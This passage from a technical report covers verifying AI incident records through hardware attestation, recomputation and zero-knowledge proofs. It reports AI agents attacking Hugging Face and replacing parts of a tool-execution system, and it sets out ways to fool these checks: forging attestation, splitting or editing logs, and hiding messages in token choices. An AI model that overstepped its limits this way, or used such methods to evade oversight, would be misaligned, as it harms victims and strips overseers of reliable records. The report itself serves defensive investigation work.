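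The owner still controls the disk and can use it to create a split view. It can stop the program, restore last week's copy of the log and restart the program. The program cannot detect that the copy is old, so it would continue from there and sign a second version of the week's entries. To prevent this, the program should fetch the latest checkpoint from the witnesses whenever it starts, and run only if its log extends that checkpoint.

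A separate logging program can record only what it receives. It would be better to build the logger into the program that serves the model, so that the program logs each output before sending it. Reviewers can confirm this by reading the code. If the code is sound, a valid attestation report shows that the program logged everything it sent out, which a hash chain cannot show. But the report covers only one program on one server, so the developer could still run the same weights on another server with no logger.

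### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report identifies a program and perhaps a weights file, but it doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind some of Apple's AI features, that had earned its finder $150,000. A server with such a flaw can produce valid reports because it is running the code that Apple approved. The hashes also stay the same if an intruder exploits a flaw to take over the program after it has loaded.

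The report also contains little information about how the model behaved. With the same weights, a model may refuse or agree to attack a server depending on its instructions, so the log must also include the prompts and settings.

Agents do much of their work through tools that run outside the model servers. If OpenAI's model servers had produced attestation reports during the July attack on Hugging Face, every report could have been valid, because the agents did their damage elsewhere. Attesting the tool-execution system too might have exposed the part that the agents replaced, but only if something hashed the code again after start-up.

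Attestation can help a developer even when there is no outside investigator to satisfy. Garland (2026) reports in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Comparing firmware hashes could reveal some such compromises.

### Private AI services in 2026

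Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The company records the hash of every server software image in a public append-only log, and it promises in *Private Cloud Compute* to publish the images within 90 days. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. To spy on one user with special software, Apple would have to list that software where researchers could find it.

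In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. The service had never before run outside Apple's own buildings (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026). Google and Apple also built software for the host machines and made it open source so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, 2026).

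Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions worth copying for incident investigations. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so that one stolen key isn't enough to defeat the check. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

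Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips. At its release, Google said that an outside auditor had checked the design and that deeper independent verification would follow. The review by NCC Group (2025) took at least 85 person-days and covered the attestation system. It can't cover software that Google installs afterward, whereas Apple's log lets researchers examine each new version.

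Meta runs a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp. *TDXRay*, a 2026 study of Intel's TDX, also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services. The technology is therefore widely used, but mainly to protect customers' data rather than to produce evidence.

### Services that keep nothing for investigators

Protecting customers this way can leave an investigator with no record of requests or answers. Apple requires "stateless computation", which means that a server uses a request to produce the answer and then keeps no trace of it. Apple's staff have no special access even during an outage, and error logs must not weaken users' privacy. If a user planned a crime with the service's help, Apple could show which software had answered the requests but would have no transcript, and the only copy might be on the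 user's phone. The lack of records will matter more as these services run agents, which Apple's models on Google's servers already support.

This conflict hardly arises for a developer's internal runs. The 2026 incidents began in evaluations, which had no customers to protect, so the developers could have combined attested software with complete transcripts. For customers' data, a service could keep encrypted transcripts for a limited time and split the key with an outside party, so that neither could read them alone. Investigators could also run approved searches inside a TEE (see "Disclosing one record without exposing the rest").

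### Measured slowdowns

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The cost depended heavily on the software:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, with optimized software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
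| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, with standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The standard software is slow because the CPU sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the commands and sent them as one, protection raised it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. Calculations on the GPU itself ran at nearly full speed, and energy use didn't rise.

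These figures cover a single server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers, so the overhead for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of servers, is still unclear. Both researchers also work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures. Protected mode also disables some of Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, which leaves investigators with fewer technical traces.

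Encrypting the links closes a gap in Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, Hopper, which has a mode for multi-GPU servers where data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise it.

### Attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks that defeat TEEs by inserting a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. The first, Battering RAM, worked against Intel and AMD servers with a device costing less than €50. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, said that maintenance staff or a government could gain the necessary access and that the attack leaves no trace. WireTap extracted SGX's attestation key using second-hand parts costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

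TEE.fail also costs less than $1,000 but works on newer servers. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and the attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with fully trusted status. The key let them sign a report claiming that any software they chose was running under protection. They also passed off an Nvidia GPU report from another computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

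Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers. A log's signing key is the same kind of secret, and a server owner who extracted it could sign a false log without changing the approved program.

The chipmakers replied that such attacks are out of scope. Intel kept to its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Current chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which lets an attacker recognize patterns. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a fix would require new hardware and isn't realistic in the near term. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, Meta said that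 WhatsApp's extra protections would stop anyone from impersonating its servers but did not dispute that an attacker could extract secrets. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of TEE.fail being used in a real attack when it came out.

Other attacks need only software, so a remote intruder, and perhaps an escaped agent, could carry them out. Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, allowed a malicious cloud host to forge AMD attestation reports. AMD has issued firmware updates, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root attestation secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP chips. Because the keys for each firmware version derive from that secret, an attacker could make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated. *TDXRay* showed that an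 operator who controls the host can observe workloads under Intel's TDX. Investigators should therefore check which chip generation produced a report, and treat reports from the oldest AMD chips as weak evidence.

### When the suspect owns the machine

The chipmakers' position makes sense for most customers. A bank that rents a cloud server worries mainly about hackers and other tenants, and it can rely on the cloud provider to keep strangers out of the building. An investigator can't rely on the company guarding the building when that company is the suspect. A developer with its own data center could open a server at any time and tamper with it using $1,000 worth of parts, and the investigator might never find out.

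Proving where a machine is doesn't solve this problem. Sakurai proposes that organizations sign the identity numbers of the chips they manage, so that anyone checking a report can see whose chip produced it. Intel and AMD have similar schemes. The check takes about five milliseconds, but the design explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines. It is more useful when a developer rents servers from a provider the investigator trusts, because the developer would then need an accomplice inside the data center to reach them.

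How far a report can be trusted therefore depends on the suspect. It is good evidence when the suspect is an agent or a remote intruder, provided the chips have current firmware. It is weaker when the suspect is an employee, who may be able to get into the server room, and weakest when the suspect is the company's managers or a government. Sending regular reports to witnesses helps somewhat, because the owner would then have to break into its own servers before the incident.

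In the dispute between countries A and B, B's government could order the data center to forge its reports. B also has reason to distrust the system, because a government with power over the chipmaker could perhaps forge a report that incriminates B. According to Sakurai, the chipmaker knows each attestation key or the secret behind it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on AI chips' own features.

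### Tamper-evident enclosures and FlexHEG

A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing cryptographic keys or permanently disabling the chip inside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting AI chips in such enclosures together with a "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. The paper calls this combination FlexHEG.

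In the more robust design, the guarantee processor sits on the chip's data connection. It reads the data directly, without relying on the AI chip's firmware, much like an off-chip network tap but inside the sealed case. The design would be open source so that rival states could look for backdoors. Its simplest use would be to keep a trustworthy log for later audits.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking past activity, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. But an attack might need only a few devices. The attack on Hugging Face could have run on as few as 18 chips, which would fit in three servers. If inspectors checked the seals on 500 of 25,000 servers at random, they would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the three. They would do much better to identify the servers that handled the suspicious traffic and inspect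 those first.

Repairs are another difficulty. If one in ten of the 96 or so daily failures at a 200,000-chip site required opening an enclosure, someone both sides trust would have to supervise about ten repairs a day. The alternative is to leave broken chips in place and accept the lost capacity.

The most secure version of FlexHEG would be built into AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building it in and waiting for the new chips to displace the old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so their goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 was never realistic for this version. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could detach them more easily. Firmware updates would be fastest, but they depend on the security features already in the chips.

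## Checking a recorded output by recomputing or proving it

Attestation fails if the record keeper can tamper with its own chips. With recomputation, the investigator avoids this weakness by rerunning the recorded model on a machine they trust and checking whether it produces the recorded output. A zero-knowledge proof lets the investigator check this without receiving the model.

### Recomputing one transcript

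Suppose an investigator doubts one transcript in a developer's log.

1. The developer hands over the transcript, the model's weights, the sampling settings and the random seed. The investigator checks each of them against the commitment made at the time of the run.
2. They load the weights on a machine that both sides trust, for instance in a sealed room at the data center.
3. The machine reads the whole transcript at once. For each position in the output, it computes which token the model would have chosen, given everything before it.
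4. The investigator compares these choices with the recorded tokens.

The check is faster than the original run because a model writes one token at a time, but a machine can process all the tokens in parallel once they are known. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says this is often three to five times faster in practice, so a check would take 20–33% of the original run's computing time. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims only about 1%, but its formula gives that figure only when the output is 99 times as long as the prompt.

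Rerunning a dangerous model this way is also safe, because the tool calls in the transcript are only text and nothing executes them. But the rerun uses the recorded tool results without checking them. If a developer altered a result that a server returned to the agent, recomputation would at most show that the agent's next output is inconsistent with the altered result.

Recomputing or proving an output requires the model's weights. The METR and Redwood team could not run the model behind most of the July attack, so it could not have recomputed those transcripts. A finished model is easy to store, since one with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB. But weights change at every step of training, and an incident may involve a model that existed for only a few minutes. Keeping the last 100 versions of a model that size would take 81 TB. The developer should also keep the serving software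 and record the type of chip the model ran on.

Finding a machine that both sides trust may be even harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure between rival states "a tall order".

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

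AI chips keep more digits but perform billions of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing at once. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and other customers' requests can affect which ones.

Usually these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one is picked, and all the text after that point may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion parameters. Although the software always picked the highest-scoring token, the runs produced 80 different outputs. The investigator's machine therefore reads the recorded text instead of generating its own, so one changed token doesn't affect the comparison of later ones.

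### Telling rounding noise from a different model

Most serving software chooses tokens at random in a repeatable way. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds noise computed from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. An investigator with the same seed can compute the same noise. The method Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced, measures how far the recorded token falls short of the winner:

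difference = max over i of (s_i + T × g_i) − (s_r + T × g_r)

Here s_i is the score of token i, g_i is its noise, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and r is the recorded token. If the recorded token has the highest total, the difference is zero. If the investigator's machine gives "read" a total of 7.29 and "open" the highest total, 7.31, the difference for a recorded "read" is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A recorded token with a total of 3.31 would have a difference of 4, which rounding almost certainly couldn't explain.

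Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine setups: one reference, four honest variations with other chips or software, and four with a deliberate change. They measured how well the average difference separated honest setups from altered ones, with the false-alarm rate held to 1%.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected a wrong seed, or weights compressed to 4 bits, within 100 to 500 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the model's working memory. On the largest model, the average failed to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of chip. One honest setup with different serving software deviated so much that the researchers left it out of the main results, so investigators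 have good reason to insist on the developer's own software.

These tests were designed for customers who suspect they are being served a cheaper model. An incident investigator is more likely to suspect an entirely different model or an edited transcript. A different model should be easier to detect than a compressed version of the right one. An edit is harder to detect because 20 false tokens in a transcript of a million barely change the average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens. On the largest model, the plain average missed the subtler version of the bug, but giving more weight to rare, large differences caught it. Investigators looking for edits should therefore examine the largest differences individually.

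This could catch forgeries that a hash chain can't, such as the sentences the *Hearsay* experiments inserted into agents' records. If each token of a forged sentence had an even chance of being the one the seed selects, a 20-token sentence would pass about once in a million tries. But a developer that could choose the seed afterward could try a million seeds. The developer must therefore commit to the seed before the run starts, and preferably someone else should contribute to it.

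### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Other tests compare activations, the intermediate values that a model computes. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues record the 128 largest values in the last layer and compress them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The investigator recomputes the values and accepts small differences. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in tests that included different types of GPU. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compressed weights.

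Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, between different types of chip, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 to match its accuracy.

Activation fingerprints do little to expose forged transcripts. A developer can write any text, run it through the real model and record genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues describe the fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". This limitation matters little to a customer who suspects that a cheaper model was used, because faking the fingerprints requires running the expensive one anyway. An investigator who suspects a forgery needs the test that uses the seed.

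### Making runs exactly repeatable

If honest runs gave identical results, the investigator could check whether the outputs were equal. Karvonen and colleagues cite work from 2025 that produced identical results on fixed hardware, using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server is handling. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since described similar software for its V4 model.

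*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to check outputs without changing the developer's server. It shows that a software simulation can exactly predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding decisions. The simulation is probably much slower than a real GPU, but that matters little when only a few disputed transcripts need checking.

Exact matching also prevents a record keeper from hiding messages in the choice of tokens, because it accepts only one token at each position. When investigators accept small deviations, the record keeper can choose among the acceptable tokens to send hidden messages at the rate mentioned earlier, about 0.1 bits per token.

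### How many records to check

As with random challenges to a network tap, k checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k if a fraction f of the records is false. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the investigator needs:

| False records | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The table assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects a false record only with probability d, the investigator has to replace f with f × d. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer cheats on 10% of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of detecting a false response. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks instead of 29.

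False alarms are an even bigger problem when forgeries are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 3 million checks would turn up about 30,000 false alarms and three real forgeries. Statistical tests like Token-DiFR are therefore suited to finding widespread cheating, while finding rare forgeries requires exact matching.

Targeted checks avoid this problem, as they do with taps. Recomputing the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face would test every one of them, even if OpenAI had billions of other records. But the investigator must first be sure of having the right transcripts.

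### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Recomputation exposes the weights to whoever controls the trusted machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, they never leave the developer:

1. The developer converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers and publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It runs this version and keeps the trace, which contains every intermediate value.
3. It commits to the trace.
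4. It proves that each value in the trace follows from earlier ones by the model's rules, starting from the given input and ending with the given output.
5. The investigator checks the proof against the commitment to the weights.

Checking the proof can be much easier than repeating the computation. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose a developer says A × B = C, where each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 550 billion steps. The investigator can instead pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) = C × r, which takes about 200 million steps. If C is wrong, the two sides almost never agree. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check that also hide A and B.

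Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because the trace is huge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a trace of about 600 billion values for 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Using whole numbers removes the rounding problem but changes the model's behavior. With Sable, the whole-number model's top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. If positions were independent, 20 tokens in a row would match about 5% of the time. A developer therefore can't use Sable to prove a transcript that its ordinary servers produced. It has to be running the whole-number version before an incident occurs.

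### How far costs have fallen

Early proofs were far too slow for practical use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. They also cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds for one pass through it. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

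Two systems released in November, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, are far faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
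| Time compared with ordinary inference | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The remaining gap is therefore about 40- to 95-fold. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Solberg measured against Sable's own whole-number software and Anthropic measured against standard serving software. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that Anthropic's comparison is with reading text in parallel. Writing text is perhaps three to five times slower, so the gap for generating a reply would be roughly 14- to 31-fold.

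Proving an output costs 40 to 95 times as much as inference, so proving every output is still too expensive for most developers. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 4–9% to the computing bill.

### Proofs for long agent transcripts

Both systems have so far proved only short texts. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and Sable up to 16,384, while many transcripts from the July attack contained millions. Proving time grows faster than text length because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. At 16,384 tokens, these comparisons already account for about half of Sable's 398 seconds.

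A proof for a single context of a million tokens would take almost nine days on one GPU, if this part of the work grows with the square of the length and the rest grows in proportion to it. Recomputing the same text would take between four and five hours. For 1,300 such transcripts, at Solberg's GPU price, recomputation would cost roughly $15,000 and proofs roughly $700,000. These are rough extrapolations for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model would cost more. For a large incident, recomputation is the better choice if the parties can agree on a machine.

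The two systems also have different weaknesses. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default proves only the single most likely next token per request. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. A truncated reply still passes, so a developer could remove a tool call from the end of an agent's message and prove the rest. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping point. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs reveal enough to leak a secret model.

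Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic is also a likely record keeper, so it matters that the code is open and that outsiders can write their own programs to check the proofs.

FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, while zkLLM relies on elliptic curves. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December extend to the curves zkLLM uses, attackers could forge its proofs.

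Proving which version of a model is running may be the first practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because customers could confirm that they are using the model that outside evaluators tested. It would also protect developers against insiders who tamper with a deployed model.

### Cheaper methods that check only part of the work

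FlashProve-Next, Song's design, avoids the whole-number version. The provider's normal servers record intermediate values as they work, and the provider later proves a random sample of the steps. Each step only has to be correct within the rounding error expected for that operation, so errors don't build up.

With the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song argues that the check is strict enough to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what it is meant to catch. But an investigation may depend on a single changed sentence. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with the default threshold, a proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

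In IMMACULATE, an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and afterward demands proof, for its own requests, of how far the model's scores were from those of an ideal, unrounded run. Guo and colleagues measured a throughput loss of about 1%. They assume that the company cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor's requests from other customers'. Neither assumption helps with a developer's internal runs, where no outside customer sends requests.

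A developer can also commit to a model's activations and later open only a few of them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a Llama 2 model this added 0.97% to the developer's time, and that checking took 0.12% of the time of an inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a whole trace of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model. The paper's proof reveals the activations along one path through the model and the weights used there.

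These methods take little compute because they check only a small part of the computation, so whether they catch a false output depends on which parts the investigator happens to open. They work well as routine checks, with full recomputation reserved for disputed transcripts.

### Verifying a training run

An investigation may also need to establish how a developer trained a model. OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood team excluded the training that produced the July behavior. A government may also deny having trained a particular model.

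Proving every step of a large training run is impractical for now. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for zero-knowledge proofs of training, takes about 131 seconds to prove a 512-token challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the commitment to the weights. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years, so any practical scheme has to rely on sampling.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed such a scheme:

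1. Before training, the developer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, it commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some entries at random.
4. The developer reruns that step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed data and weights, and that they match the tapped traffic.

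If an error affects 1% of the entries, checking 4,605 random entries has a probability of about 10^−20 of missing it. The check would very probably miss an error in a single entry. The proofs cover the GPU's rounded arithmetic, so the developer doesn't need a whole-number version. The final weights of each step are the starting weights of the next, which links all the steps of the run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029.

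This is optimistic, because the researchers list 13 open problems and have not measured the complete system. They think the riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, and say that nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean in the GPU's own arithmetic, since they also describe whole-number systems that have done it for larger models. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Both are central to how developers build today's agents, so even if the design is finished on schedule, it could verify only the first stage of their training.

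### What a match establishes

A match shows that this model can produce this output from this input, but not that the run took place at the recorded time or that it was the only run.

A developer could try to hide an attack by one of its agents by giving the same model a harmless task, recording the result and presenting it as the agent's transcript. Every token will match when an auditor recomputes the transcript, because the model did write it. Song states the same limit for proofs, which show that a provider holds a valid trace but not which GPU ran what. The swap fails if the developer had to commit to the transcript soon after the original run, or if a network tap captured the real input.

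Recomputation can also help connect an attack to a model. An investigator could take commands from a victim's log and compute how likely each of the suspect's models was to write them. This test works without the seed, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it then needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes. Their tests also used the full prompt, which a victim usually lacks, so the result could suggest which model wrote the commands but not prove it.

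In the dispute between countries A and B, the data center in B might open 10,000 transcripts and have every one match. A would then know that the data center's models could have written them. But an attack run in an unlogged 10,001st transcript would not affect the matches, so A would still need to account for the site's chips and outgoing traffic.

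## Disclosing one record without exposing the rest

Opening 10,000 transcripts, as in the dispute between countries A and B, exposes thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the attack. An investigator usually has a much narrower question.

Suppose a victim's firewall recorded a command that downloads a script from 203.0.113.7. An investigator asks an AI developer whether any account sent that command through an agent between 14:00 and 15:00 on July 11. If the developer logs 600,000 entries a minute, that hour contains 36 million entries, of which at most a handful are relevant.

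### Opening three fields of one entry

Say the developer finds a match. The entry has eight fields, and the investigator needs three of them for now:

| Number | Field | Opened? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account | No |
| 2 | Command | Yes |
| 3 | Input | No |
| 4 | Model | Yes |
| 5 | Output | No |
| 6 | Permission | No |
| 7 | Result | No |
| 8 | Time | Yes |

This works if the developer committed to each field separately when it wrote the entry. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes a format for doing so, in which 0 stands for a zero byte:

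c = H(name, 0, salt, 0, value)

Each field gets its own random salt of at least 128 bits. The hash includes the field's name so that the developer can't pass off a commitment to the output as a commitment to the command. The zero bytes mark where each part ends, but a random salt can also contain a zero byte, and the draft lets salts vary in length. A dishonest developer could therefore prepare a commitment that opens in two ways, which fixing the salt's length would prevent.

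The eight commitments, C1 to C8, form a small Merkle tree, and the log stores its root. To open the three fields, the developer sends their names, values and salts, along with four hashes: C1, C3, C7 and N5-6. The investigator then checks the entry:

1. Compute C2, C4 and C8 from the opened fields.
2. N1-4 = H(H(C1, C2), H(C3, C4))
3. N5-8 = H(N5-6, H(C7, C8))
4. entry root = H(N1-4, N5-8)

An inclusion proof then shows that this root is in the log under a witnessed checkpoint. If a judge later orders the developer to name the account, the developer only has to send one more value and its salt, because the investigator already has C1.

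Reilly also wants the developer to sign each disclosure together with the recipient's name, so that a leaked copy identifies whoever leaked it. This would catch only careless leakers, because someone who strips off the signature can still use the salts and hashes to prove that the opened fields are authentic.

### Why every field needs its own salt

The four hashes in the proof include the commitment to the account. Without a salt, the investigator could find the account by hashing a list of known email addresses. A high-end graphics card computes roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could test five billion addresses in a quarter of a second, or every prompt of eight lowercase letters in about ten seconds. A command in a known format with an unknown IPv4 address has only 4.3 billion possibilities.

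Nobody can enumerate long prompts this way, but anyone who suspects a particular text can confirm it. Each field needs its own salt, because if the whole entry shared one, disclosing the time would also reveal the salt, and the investigator could then use it to guess the account.

Reilly's draft forbids prompts and personal identifiers in a public register of a company's AI systems, even as salted commitments, because anyone who obtains the salt can confirm a guess at the original value. That is sensible for a public register, but an incident log can't follow the rule without losing the fields that investigators need most. Keeping the field commitments private and giving witnesses only the root of the whole log can reduce the risk.

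### Redactable signatures, SD-JWT and BBS

Several kinds of signature also let someone reveal part of a signed record. They differ in what they hide and in whether two recipients can tell that they hold parts of the same record:

| Method | What stays hidden | Can recipients link two disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| Redactable signature | The removed parts and, in some schemes, the fact that anything was removed | Usually |
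| SD-JWT | The closed fields and, with dummy hashes, how many there are | Yes |
| BBS | The closed fields and the signature itself | Only through the opened fields |

With a redactable signature, anyone who holds a signed document can black out parts of it and derive a valid signature for the rest, without the signing key. This suits long transcripts. Suppose a transcript has 1,024 messages and the developer wants to hide one. If each message has an independent salt, the developer has to send the other 1,023 salts. If it generated the salts from a tree of random seeds, it can send ten seeds instead, and the investigator can use them to compute every salt except the hidden message's. Investigators should insist on a scheme that shows where the gaps are.

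SD-JWT is a standard format for digital credentials, and the European Union's digital identity wallets use it. The issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one per field, and the holder reveals the name, value and salt of the fields it chooses. Every recipient sees the same signature and hashes, so if the victim received the command and the regulator received the account, they could match their copies and link the command to the account. An issuer can avoid this by signing a separate copy for each recipient, with different salts.

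A BBS signature is a single 80-byte value that covers a list of fields. Instead of showing the signature, the holder gives each recipient a new zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list containing the disclosed fields. Two proofs from the same signature can't be linked by the proof data alone, but an exact time or unusual command among the disclosed fields would still link them. In the current draft standard, a proof that hides five fields takes 432 bytes. Someone who could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that BBS relies on could forge entries.

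BBS loses most of its advantage in a log because the investigator also needs proof that the entry is in the log, and an ordinary inclusion proof identifies the entry to anyone who sees it. BBS is more useful for receipts. A developer could sign a receipt for each of a customer's requests, and the customer could later show parts of different receipts to different investigators without letting them combine the parts.

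### Proving that no entry matches

The developer can prove that the answer is yes by opening a matching entry. If the developer says no, the investigator can't tell whether the search was honest, and opening the command field of all 36 million entries to check would again give the investigator bulk access.

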